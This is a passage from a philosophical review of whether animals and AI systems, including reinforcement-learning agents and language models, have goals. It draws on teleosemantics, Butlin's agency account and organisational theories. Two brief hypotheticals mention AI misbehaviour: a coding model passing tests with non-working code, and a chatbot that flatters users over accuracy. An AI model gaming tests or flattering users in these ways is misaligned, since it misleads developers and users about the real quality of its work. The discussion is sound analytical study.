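| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Fitness is the same whether or not a hungry agent is also thirsty, but the best reward function penalises thirst by 0.04 per step. Singh and colleagues ignored the two fed states when calculating this penalty because the agent was so rarely in them. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst.

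The size of the penalty seems to explain why it works. A drink keeps thirst away for ten steps on average, so it spares a hungry agent about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 in penalties, slightly less than the 0.5 for a typical meal. The agent starts to benefit as soon as it drinks, whereas with a purely fitness-based reward it benefits only if it then finds its way to the food and eats. If the penalty is too large, though, the agent focuses so much on avoiding thirst that it doesn't eat enough.

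Q-learning eventually finds the best behaviour for whatever reward it receives, so an agent rewarded only for fitness should also learn to drink, given unlimited time. The thirst penalty helps because lives are short and learners are imperfect. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the world. This strengthens the explanation for why animals don't want fitness, since the agent here could get a fitness reward at every step and still did better with a different one.

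In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food. It could eat only in the single step when a box was half open, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not gain fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant than other states for a hungry agent. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes, and had already learned how to do it when food appeared. An observer would probably call the early behaviour play or curiosity.

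These experiments show which rewards selection would favour, but not that selection would find them. Singh and colleagues defined fitness themselves and had the computer go through a list of reward functions, with no mutation or reproduction. Still, a lineage of such agents that came to find thirst unpleasant would outcompete one that didn't, so the result fits well with animals having a drive to drink as well as a drive to eat.

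### Reward circuits in the brain

Real animals must have something like Ackley and Littman's evaluation network. Byrnes places most of it in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the steering subsystem. His learning subsystem consists of the cortex and the other parts of the brain that he thinks learn from scratch.

In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone praises Byrnes's synthesis. He had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many highly specific cost functions, similar to the losses in AI, which train different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal needs. In his interview with Patel, published as *Adam Marblestone*, he argues that the brain's "secret sauce" is its reward functions, not its architecture. If so, these functions might partly explain why children learn from so little data.

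Chen and Macosko find support for the division in recent maps of every cell type in the mouse brain. The cortex has a huge number of neurons but largely repeats the same types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem have far more distinct types. Chen and Macosko suggest that a learning system can grow by adding copies of one design, much as engineers add layers to a network, while each inborn drive or reflex needs its own circuit. This would also explain how the human cortex could grow to twice the size of the chimpanzee cortex in about 6 million years.

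Stimulation experiments give more direct evidence that particular cells produce particular drives. Researchers have caused thirst, itching, nausea, a feeling of suffocation and something like loneliness in rodents by stimulating specific groups of cells. In a few human patients, stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair, shame or extreme generosity.

The stimulation experiments are strong evidence that these regions contain inherited circuits for specific drives. The evidence for a clean division of the whole brain is weaker. Many of the distinct cell types may control the body without rewarding anything. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order while breathing pauses, and Chen and Macosko themselves assign this to the steering subsystem. Their paper is also a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. And the number of cell types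 in the cortex doesn't show that it starts out without useful knowledge. Zador's evidence about monkeys and faces leaves that question open.

The steering circuits are not completely fixed either. Chen and Macosko note that the strength of different drives changes with puberty, body fat and social dominance. They see this as closer to updating a few settings than to the learning in the cortex.

The explanation of animals' goals requires only that animals inherit some reward signals and learn from them what to pursue. It doesn't require a sharp boundary, and it doesn't cover inborn reactions such as a mouse's escape from a dark shape.

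### Reinforcement learning has the same form

The horse's goal of reaching the bucket comes directly from its own experience of getting oats there. Natural selection explains why oats taste good to horses, but it never acted on the goal of reaching that particular bucket.

Reinforcement learning in AI has the same form, except that engineers choose the reward signal. Chen and Macosko compare the steering subsystem to the reward in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and developed all its strategies from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Neither AlphaZero nor the language model InstructGPT chose its reward, just as animals don't choose their innate preferences.

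The horse got its goal by learning, so anyone who thinks that only evolved creatures can have goals has to explain why the origin of the reward signal matters so much. The comparison gives less support to the idea that pretraining produces goals, because pretraining involves no reward.

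## Does having a goal require a history of selection?

Many philosophers think a system's past determines whether it can have goals, but they disagree about whether that past has to include evolution.

Philosophers who think a goal requires a history of selection start from the fact that anything with a goal can succeed or fail. A glacier grinds up rock as it slides down a valley, but as Butlin points out, it cannot do this correctly or incorrectly. A horse that runs to the wrong gate for its oats, however, has made a mistake. A mistake requires a standard, and these philosophers think the horse's history supplies it.

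### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a general definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out. The function of X is Z if and only if:

1. Z is a result of X's being there.
2. X is there because it does Z.

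Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because hearts thump.

Wright's definition is too broad. If a man grips a live electric pole, the current may stop him from letting go. His grip then continues because it lets the current through, so by the definition, letting the current through is the grip's function. Butlin mentions a similar case from Christopher Boorse, in which a gas leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The definition also doesn't fit broken parts well, since a heart that has stopped pumping no longer produces the result that is supposed to be its function.

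Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander solved these problems by tying functions to selection. In Neander's version, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led selection to favour the genes behind the part. Philosophers call this the selected-effects theory. The gas leak has no history of selection, so keeping repairers away isn't its function.

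The theory also explains how a part can fail to perform its function. The function of the pineal gland, a small gland in the brain, is to secrete the hormone melatonin. A diseased gland that can't secrete any still has this function because it is a pineal gland, and selection favoured earlier pineal glands for secreting melatonin.

Some philosophers add that the selection has to be recent. Penguins descend from birds whose wings evolved for flight, but a penguin's flippers aren't failing when they don't lift it off the ground.

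### From hearts to thoughts and desires

Millikan and David Papineau used the same idea to explain what thoughts and desires are about. Frogs flick out their tongues at anything small, dark and moving. If a frog snaps at a drifting speck of dirt, we want to say that it mistook the dirt for food. But if a state in the frog's brain represented whatever caused it, that state would correctly represent the dirt, and the frog could never be wrong.

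Millikan looks at the frog's system for catching prey, which uses the state. This system helped ancestral frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped. She concludes that the state represents food, so a frog that snaps at dirt has made an error.

Neander disagrees. She thinks the state represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eyes can't detect whether an object is nutritious. On her account, a frog that snaps at an inedible dark speck has seen it correctly and is just unlucky. Selection favoured the frog's visual system because responding to such objects helped the frog catch them, and catching them fed it. Every link in this chain contributed, so the history alone doesn't clearly settle which one the state represents.

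Papineau starts with desires. On his theory, a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour that type of desire. A desire counts as a desire for food because selection favoured desires of that type for making our ancestors get food. A belief is then about whatever has to be true for the desire to succeed. If a desire for food and a belief together send someone to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

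Papineau's account fits hunger well but has trouble with desires whose object differs from their evolutionary benefit, such as wanting sex but not babies. It also has trouble with new desires, such as wanting to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns, which nobody's ancestors wanted but someone could start wanting tomorrow. Papineau can reply that new desires combine older concepts, each with its own history. He would then have to explain why some desires get their content this way and others get it directly from selection.

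A story by Paul Pietroski illustrates the problem with goals. In a population of colour-blind creatures called kimu, a mutation lets some see red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state that red produces in them represents the absence of snorf, because that is what helped the kimu to survive. Pietroski replies that the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted among the snorf, because they enjoy seeing red.

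Millikan accepts this consequence of her theory, but Pietroski seems to be right about what the kimu want. They steer toward red things and change course when the red things move, while the snorf don't affect their behaviour. Selection explains why the kimu have their goal, but we can't infer the goal directly from the benefit that made it spread.

### The man from the swamp

In 1987 Donald Davidson described a more radical problem for theories based on history. By coincidence, particles in a swamp form an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman walks out, talks like Davidson and fools his friends, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On the selected-effects theory, his heart has no function. If thoughts and desires depend on functions, he has no thoughts or desires either, even as he reaches for a glass of water, which most people find hard to believe.

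One answer is that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable. Everything we meet that is as intricate as a human body has a history of selection or design, so we assume a purpose out of habit. Fred Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a replica of his old Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody made the gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we are tempted to call it broken. Dretske thinks we should correct our intuition about Swampman in the same way.

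The comparison is less convincing for minds than for gauges. Swampman's brain is physically identical to Davidson's, so many philosophers would expect him to have conscious experiences. If he has an experience of red, he presumably seems to see something red, and that looks like a thought about the world. Dretske avoided this by denying that Swampman is conscious, which is at least as hard to believe as the original conclusion.

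The other answer is that the case is irrelevant, because the theory is about what thoughts are and not about how we would describe imaginary cases. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but wasn't made of H₂O wouldn't be water, even if everyone called it that. Similarly, Swampman's inner states might look just like desires without being desires. This answer works only if the best theory of real desires involves history, so it defends against the objection without giving a reason to believe the theory.

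Swampman may lack goals for only a moment. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, suggests that his thoughts might mean nothing when he first appears, but that his brain would immediately start correcting them as he looks around, so he would soon have a history of his own. This reply works only if learning can do the same job as evolution.

A trained network has a history, unlike Swampman. Even a downloaded copy has its weights because training produced them. The equivalent of Swampman would be a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match those of a working model. So if goals require a history, the remaining question is whether training is the right kind.

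### Does the history have to be evolutionary?

Dretske thought that evolution was the wrong kind. He held that an animal acts, as opposed to merely reacting, when its own learning has put its thoughts in control of its behaviour. His conditions, as Butlin presents them, are:

1. The system has an internal state that is correlated with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state.
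3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

The bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird comes to peck whenever that state occurs. Pecking got it food because the state occurred when red pellets were there, so what the state indicates helps explain why this bird now pecks. Dretske would say that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it and pecks for that reason.

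He contrasted this with the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. The plant must have some internal state that tracks the season and causes the change. But it never learned to do this, and it would be strange to say that it acts on a belief about the date.

Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter so much, since evolution or a designer could have set up the same link between surroundings, internal state and behaviour. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement, the scarlet gilia and thermostats would count as agents. He also suggests that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into making it. He admits that these points do not fully justify the requirement.

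Dennett's objection remains fairly strong. An account of action has to exclude thermostats, but it could exclude them for being too simple. Dretske's view also has odd consequences for animals. It implies that a spider able to hunt as soon as it hatches is not acting during its first hunt, however well it adjusts to its prey's movements, but might be acting during later hunts that look much the same.

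Whatever its weaknesses, this view is the reverse of the argument that only evolved creatures can have goals. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because artificial things are not products of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks. Trained networks are products of learning, so Dretske's reason doesn't apply to them.

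Other philosophers accept both kinds of history. Nicholas Shea argues that natural selection and learning from feedback can each give something a function, since in both a feature persists because of its effects. To exclude cases like the gas leak, he points out that selection and learning regularly build complex systems that reliably produce outcomes. Justin Garson proposes a broader notion of selection that doesn't require copying. If some connections in a brain persist because of what they do while others disappear, that could count as selection even though no connection is copied.

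According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who base mental content on functions rarely count only functions that come from evolution. Most would therefore not accept the premise that would rule out goals in every trained network. They have good reason, since a theory based only on evolutionary history can't easily explain learned goals such as the horse's.

### What kind of learning produces goals?

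In Butlin's view, not every kind of learning gives a system goals. The image recogniser AlexNet meets Dretske's three conditions. Training gives it an internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas, and because of this correlation, it learns to answer "panda" when the pattern occurs. But Butlin thinks it would be wrong to call AlexNet an agent, because it performs a function, as a heart does, without pursuing anything.

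He therefore separates the histories that produce functions from the narrower group that produces goals. Selection and learning share five elements:

| Element | In natural selection | In learning |
|---|---|---|
| Something whose features persist or change | A population and its traits | A system and its habits or weights |
| An environment | The surroundings of the population | Whatever the system interacts with |
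| Inputs | The conditions that a new generation faces | What the system receives |
| Outputs that have effects | What the organisms do | What the system does |
| Feedback that determines which features persist | Numbers of offspring | Reward or error |

When a feature persists because of its effects, producing those effects becomes its function. Goals require something more, which Butlin calls sensitivity to instrumental value. An output has instrumental value if it helps to bring about something good later on. On his account, a system is an agent, and so has goals, if and only if:

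1. It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning.
2. Information about how its outputs affect its later inputs influences this process, and the process has the function of promoting a certain kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level, meets both conditions. It receives the screen's pixels, chooses joystick moves and gets the game score as its reward. It learns by Q-learning, the method Singh and colleagues used for their hungry and thirsty agents.

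This makes the learning sensitive to later effects, as a game with two choices illustrates. The system can take a coin worth 2 points, which ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to a treasure worth 10. All estimates start at zero, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, and each new estimate replaces the old one. The first time the system opens the door and takes the treasure, its estimate for taking the treasure rises to 10, while its estimate for opening the door stays at 0. The next time it opens the door, that estimate becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. From then on it prefers the door to the coin because opening the door leads to the treasure.

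AlexNet could not learn anything like this, because its answer about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training corrects each answer separately.

Butlin applies the account to several other systems:

| System | Is it an agent? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| R-Max, which learns a model of its environment and looks several steps ahead | Yes | It chooses moves for their later rewards |
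| Monte Carlo control, which averages the total reward that followed each move in past games | Yes | Later effects shape the averages, even though the system doesn't represent which situation a move leads to |
| A planner that gets a complete model of its environment from a programmer | No | It doesn't learn |
| A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Generally no | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next |
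| A network trained to copy a reinforcement learner's moves | No | Its own training ignored the later effects of its moves |
| A language model that has had only pretraining | No | Its guesses in training didn't affect the text that came next |

Engineers often stop training a system before they put it to use. Butlin thinks such a system is still an agent, because its outputs result from the right kind of process. He also thinks systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do.

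The copying network is the hardest case for Butlin. Suppose it makes the same moves as DQN in every situation. If a door moves, both go to its new position, and if a coin becomes worth more than the treasure, both take the coin or both fail to. Butlin says DQN has goals and the copy doesn't, because the later effects of moves shaped DQN's learning directly but shaped the copy's learning only through the origin of its training data. He accepts a similar conclusion about Swampman, who he thinks would not be an agent when he first appeared.

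By the working definition of a goal, either both networks have the goal or neither does, because they steer toward the same outcomes. Part of the disagreement is about what the word "goal" means. Butlin asks when a whole system's behaviour is subject to a standard of success. He says he isn't trying to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or what separates an animal's goal-directed behaviour from its habits. A rat that keeps running to where the water used to be has only a habit by the psychologists' test, but it can still be an agent in Butlin's sense.

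### Language models trained on long tasks

Butlin judges pretrained language models by how they learn rather than by what they do afterwards. When people use such a model, each word it produces becomes part of its input, so planning ahead would be useful. But nothing in its pretraining rewarded it for choosing one word to make a later one possible. He adds that a model that predicts conversations well could take actions if it could also evaluate the possible outcomes and choose its words accordingly.

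He was writing in 2022 and mentioned reinforcement learning for language models only briefly, so the following application of his condition to later models is not his own. For example, developers might train a model to fix faults in software. The model reads some code, runs a test, reads the error message, edits a file and runs the test again. At the end it gets a reward if the program works. The training program then makes the moves in successful attempts more likely.

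This seems to meet the condition. Each command changes what the model reads next, and running a test can be worthwhile solely because of what it makes possible later. The training program may give the whole attempt a single score without identifying which command helped, but Monte Carlo control also learns from total rewards, and Butlin counts it as sufficient. The same reasoning would apply if developers used an evolution strategy to tune the model on such tasks, since the score would still depend on the effects of whole series of commands.

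The case is less clear for models such as InstructGPT, which were rewarded for single responses. If each word counts as an output, earlier words affect later inputs and the reward comes at the end, as in a short game. If the whole response counts as one output, it doesn't affect which prompt comes next in training. Butlin's condition leaves open whether an output is a word or a whole response.

Even a model trained on long tasks may be only partly an agent in this sense. Most of its abilities come from pretraining, where it learned to continue text written by people. If it runs a test because programmers in its training text usually did so at that point, it resembles the network that copies DQN. If it does so because running tests led to rewards, it is acting, though a single command could have both causes.

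It also isn't obvious what the model's goal would be. Suppose it gets its reward when its code passes a set of tests. In successful attempts, writing working code, passing the tests and getting the reward happened together, much as dark specks, prey and nutrition went together in the frog's history. If the model later finds a way to pass the tests with code that doesn't work, it seems to have succeeded on Butlin's account, which ties goals to reward, though its developers would say it has failed.

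### Why predicting the next word may not be a goal

Richard Sutton reached a similar view of pretraining by a different argument in a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*. Sutton regards having a goal as the essence of intelligence. When Patel suggested that a language model has the goal of predicting the next token, Sutton replied that this isn't a goal because "It doesn't change the world." During pretraining, the next token is the same whatever the model predicts.

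A chatbot's words change the world when people read them and act on them, but they have this effect only after pretraining. On Butlin's account, this matters because a model can't learn to use an effect that its outputs never had while it was learning.

Patel granted that prediction isn't a goal about the external world, and turned to reinforcement learning. Models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he thought such a model seems to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton partly agreed, saying that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he called mathematics a special case, closer to planning with known rules, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn what its actions lead to.

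Sutton's concession is a large one, because if a language model can have the goal of finding a proof, then being a language model doesn't prevent it from having goals. His remaining objection is about how well these models understand the consequences of their actions, which affects how good they are at reaching a goal more than whether they have one.

Sutton also thinks that models lack something because they don't learn from what happens while people use them. After a chatbot answers, it gets no feedback on whether the answer was right, and he takes this as a sign that it has no goal. He repeated the point about learning in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* in 2026, stressing that a language model's weights never change as it interacts with people. Butlin's view of systems that have stopped learning seems more plausible. A horse that lost the ability to learn would still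 run to the bucket for oats, and it would still have failed if the bucket was missing.

### Training history or present use?

Philosophers have also argued about whether training counts as selection. Goldstein and Levinstein say in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that it does, because training keeps combinations of weights that reduce the loss and changes those that don't. On their view, a combination of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. They acknowledge that mutations are random while training moves the weights in a useful direction, but they don't think this difference affects whether the weights have functions. Whitelam and colleagues' proof supports them, because it showed that small random mutations followed by selection approximate gradient descent.

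Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that training on text can select for models that keep track of the world, because representing some physics helps a model predict the words of a physics textbook. They cite an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without telling it the rules or showing it a board. A second program could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. When the experimenters edited this activity to change the represented state of a square, the model's predictions changed to match. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but find the evidence that the models have desires and plans inconclusive.

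*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that current language models have trouble meeting the requirement of a selection history. It claims that a pretrained model's internal states represent which words tend to occur together, and that later training redirects them toward what people believe, as expressed in text and in people's ratings.

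*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes setting training history aside. AI systems are artefacts, so their functions could come from what people design, deploy or use them for. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the "deployment function" of answering them, even if it was trained to predict text. The function of a part inside the chatbot is then whatever that part contributes to answering the questions.

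The engineers need not know that the part exists. Roman concrete lasts unusually long in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans did not know about the plates, but forming them still helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted it to do. The abstract also argues that deployment functions suit researchers who study the insides of models, because these researchers usually want to know how a part helps or harms the model's present work and care little about the part's history.

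The ICML paper and the deployment proposal both concern what a model's internal states represent, not whether the model has goals, but their conclusions can affect which goals it could have. If a model's states represented only words, it could hardly have the goal of repairing a program. But the doubts raised in the ICML paper are strongest for pretraining. Reinforcement learning on software tasks rewards the model for effects on files and programs, which favors states that represent more than text.

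The function a model gets from its deployment is a less promising basis for goals. A hammer has the function of driving nails because people use it for that, but the goal belongs to the carpenter. Two companies could deploy identical copies of a model, one to sell insurance and the other to teach French. The copies would have different functions, but they would respond in the same way to the same text.

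The proposal would also hide the difference between what a system is deployed to do and what it steers toward, which matters in practice. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to give accurate answers, but its training rewarded it for pleasing people, and it now flatters users even when accuracy suffers. Judged by its deployment function, the chatbot is malfunctioning. That may be true, but it doesn't help predict what the chatbot will do next, whereas knowing that it steers toward approval does.

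### Goals without any history

That kind of prediction is the basis of Dennett's own view. To take what he calls the intentional stance toward a system, we assume it has certain beliefs and desires and work out what it would do if it acted sensibly on them. Dennett holds that if this predicts the system's behaviour well, and better than any simpler method we could manage, the system has those beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. We expect a chess grandmaster to find strong moves because we assume she wants to win, and we can expect the same of a chess program.

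On this view Swampman has goals from the moment he appears, and the network that copies DQN has whatever goals DQN has. Whether a language model has goals depends on whether its behaviour is stable enough. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly consider whether a model's outputs are consistent enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. A model that pursues opposite aims in different conversations because of small changes in wording would be a poor candidate for having goals.

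The usual objection to defining goals without a history of selection is that it makes them too easy to have. We can predict a thermostat's behavior by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, though we gain almost nothing by this. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* raises a related problem about meaning. Somewhere in the universe, gas particles have probably drifted into the shape of "1+1=2" by chance. If only present structure matters, it is hard to explain why this shape means nothing, whereas a theory based on history can immediately rule out its having a meaning.

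James Diacoumis, a commenter quoted in the post, suggests excluding the gas but keeping Swampman by considering how a system's parts work together now. A frog has one mechanism that produces signals about flies and another that uses them to aim its tongue. Swampman's brain has equivalents of both, but the gas has neither. Other theories that don't require selection are based on whether a system maintains itself, as living things do.

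Whether having a goal requires a history of selection affects what counts as evidence that a model has one. Butlin's view requires us to know how the model learned, because two models that behave identically can differ in whether they have goals. On Dennett's view, a model's training is only a clue, and we find out whether it has a goal by changing its circumstances and seeing whether it still heads for the same outcome.

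## Does having a goal require a life to preserve?

People who think that goals require a life to preserve may be making the conceptual claim that only a system that must act to keep existing can have goals of its own. Or they may be predicting that AI systems won't try to survive or dominate, because those drives come from evolution. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other.

### Functions without a history

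The conceptual claim comes partly from work on what makes pumping blood the function of a heart. The selected-effects theory explains this by the heart's evolutionary past. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) explains it by how the animal works now. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) summarises this as the idea that a trait's function is its contribution to maintaining an organisation that in turn maintains the trait. The blood a heart pumps carries oxygen to the whole body, including the heart muscle, so a heart that stops pumping soon dies along with the animal. The heart's thumping noise is not a function, because it does not help keep the animal alive. On this account, Swampman's heart would have a function from its first beat, even though it has no evolutionary past.

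A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat melts the wax it burns. Mossio and colleagues argue that to have functions, a self-maintaining system must also be closed, meaning roughly that its parts depend on one another in a loop, and differentiated, meaning that different parts contribute in different ways. A flame has no parts comparable to a heart and lungs. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adds that organisms use energy to build structures, such as enzymes and membranes, which then direct more energy into keeping the organism going.

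The main rival is an older definition of goals in terms of feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces it to a 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, which explained purposeful behaviour by negative feedback, where a machine corrects its course according to how far it is from a target. Mossio and colleagues repeat the philosopher Mark Bedau's objection that such definitions also cover physical systems that just settle into equilibrium. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when pushed, but it isn't trying to get there. A living thing, by contrast, has to keep working to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that this distinguishes agents from other physical systems.

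The marble is also a problem for the working definition of a goal, but a definition can exclude it without requiring a life to preserve. Abel and Ho's requirement that a goal combine with new knowledge rules out marbles and thermostats. That requirement would probably also rule out bacteria, which defenders of the organisational account regard as clear examples of agents.

### A bacterium and a software agent

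In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned the idea of self-maintenance into a test with three conditions. Their standard example is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. The bacterium senses only whether the sugar concentration rises or falls as it swims. When the concentration rises, its flagella, the threads that propel it, switch their direction of rotation less often. The bacterium therefore turns less often and, on average, ends up where there is more sugar.

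In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the conditions to ChatGPT and to the "agents" that developers build by giving a language model extra memory, planning routines and tools. An agent that repairs software is one example.

**Individuality.** An agent must maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. A gas in a container fails this condition because only the container holds it together. The bacterium meets it because its metabolism produces its membrane and the metabolism's own components. The software agent fails it because people and data centres keep it running. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard even to say what the individual would be, because the weights transform whatever text they receive and the hardware runs whatever program it is given.

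**Interactional asymmetry** means that an agent must sometimes be the one that changes how it and its environment interact. When a cat pulls her kitten close, the kitten gets the warmth it needs, but the mother is the one acting. The agent doesn't have to supply most of the energy. A bird can glide on the wind with only slight wing movements, and someone who dives off a cliff falls much like someone who slips, though only the diver started the fall.

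Barandiaran and Almendros think language models partially meet this condition. A plain chatbot waits for a prompt, but it reads its own output as it writes, and with the right tools it can give itself instructions. They still call it fundamentally reactive. That seems too harsh for the software agent, which largely determines what it reads next by choosing which tests to run, and a bacterium also reacts to whatever it swims into.

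Normativity requires that the standard by which things go well or badly for a system come from the system itself. A person with Parkinson's disease produces their own tremors, but the tremors don't serve any goal or norm of theirs. The bacterium meets the condition because sugar keeps it alive and poisons damage it, whatever an observer may think. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a language model doesn't meet it, because the loss and rewards used to train it came from outside and it faces no risk of falling apart if it fails.

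They also say that ChatGPT doesn't realise it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to check. This is weak evidence, since they also describe newer reasoning models with built-in checks. But a system can detect an error without having anything to lose from it, so their main point still holds.

Under the full definition given by Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent must change its interaction with its environment in ways that help maintain the processes that make up the agent. A software agent that repairs a program does not meet this definition, however active it is, because the repair does nothing to keep the agent in existence.

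Barandiaran and colleagues say life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because other networks of processes might also sustain themselves by what they do. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, proposes building AI from units that compete for a limited supply of computational energy and dissolve if they run out. The proposal is theoretical, and people would still write the rule that determines which units last.

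Jaeger would not accept even a successful version as a true agent. In a cell, the genes specify enzymes, and the cell needs those enzymes to read and copy the genes. A computer's software is separate from its hardware, so a program can simulate a self-producing cell without producing any of the machine it runs on. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

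### Goals that don't help anyone survive

People often pursue goals that don't help them survive. A mathematician may spend years on a theorem with no practical use, and a hunger striker refuses food. If all goals came from the need to stay alive, such goals would be hard to explain.

Jaeger holds that an organism's primary goal is to continue existing. He explains most self-sacrifice as a way of helping offspring, relatives or other members of the species, and treats human suicide as a rare exception. But an animal that dies for its relatives destroys the organisation that was supposed to be the source of its goals, even though it may help to spread its genes. Jaeger therefore has to explain the sacrifice by natural selection rather than self-maintenance, which gives up part of his original idea.

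A better answer comes from Barandiaran and Almendros, who say that human goals go beyond biological values because a person is also a network of habits that sustain one another. One of the pair wants to write a good paper about GPT because he identifies as a philosopher, and writing such papers helps maintain that identity. On this view, a goal can be a person's own without helping their body survive.

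But this makes the requirement much easier to meet. Suppose a software agent keeps notes on a long project. The notes lead it to continue the project, and as it works it writes more notes. This pattern also sustains itself and would end if the agent stopped. Defenders of the account could say that notes are too simple to form an identity, but then they would be excluding the agent because its notes lack complexity, not because it lacks a life.

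Nahas also thinks that purposes come from organisms, but he finds that theories of self-maintenance allow too narrow a range of goals. He proposes instead that an agent pursues a way of life, made up of many activities that fit together over its life cycle.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, don't require an agent to be alive. In their model, what an agent does always depends on its surroundings, the ways it can act, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual. A cat that has taken to pushing glasses off tables is an agent, but a single-celled organism isn't, because its responses seem to depend on what kind of organism it is and not on its own experience. They therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the bacterium. They concluded that the language models of the time were not agents either, for a reason unrelated to being alive,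 but thought that combining an existing agent architecture with added modules might produce one.

### Whose goal is it?

Jaeger also argues that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, because people provide its instructions, objectives and data. Nahas makes a related distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose. A knife is for cutting only because someone made it or uses it to cut, whereas an organism's activity is directed toward its own growth, survival and reproduction.

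A system can pursue a goal that a designer gave it. A farmer may breed and train a sheepdog to gather sheep, but it is still the dog that races to head off a straying ewe. Like a designed system, an animal doesn't choose the reward signals it inherits.

Jaeger could reply that herding is part of the sheepdog's own life, while a program has only its users' purposes. This difference is real, but it concerns whether the goal is the system's own, in the sense that the system gains or loses by the outcome. That is separate from whether it pursues a goal. A software agent may have nothing to gain from working code and still steer toward it, trying another repair when the first one fails.

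### Two creatures with the same task

On the organisational account, whether a system has goals depends on its internal organisation rather than on what it achieves. Albantakis (2017) argues for this approach in *A Tale of Two Animats*, using simulated creatures that evolved to do the same task.

Each creature, or "animat", moved left or right in a world 16 units wide and 36 high while blocks fell one at a time, drifting sideways. It had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3, and its fitness was the number it handled correctly. Its brain had up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, each either on or off. The brains began with no connections and evolved through random mutation and selection for 60,000 generations. Albantakis and her colleagues ran this with 50 separate populations, and 13 of them produced animats that handled every block correctly.

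Six of those 13 had brains with feedback connections. Albantakis compares one of these brains, in which two hidden elements influence each other, with a brain in which signals flow only forward from sensors to motors. Both evolved under selection for the same task, and both performed it perfectly. An observer could describe either one as trying to catch small blocks.

She tells them apart using integrated information theory, which was developed as a theory of consciousness. The theory assigns a system a number, Φ (phi), that roughly measures how much its parts constrain one another in ways that would be lost if the system were divided. In a brain that only feeds forward, at least one part isn't affected by the rest, so Φ is zero. The pair of elements with feedback has a Φ above zero. Albantakis concludes that this pair forms a unit with its own boundary, while the other brain is just a series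 of switches with no "self" for the goal to belong to.

She doesn't claim that the animat with feedback has goals. Its two hidden elements give it at most three internal mechanisms, and she thinks having goals of one's own requires an enormous number. She considers integration necessary for such goals but not sufficient.

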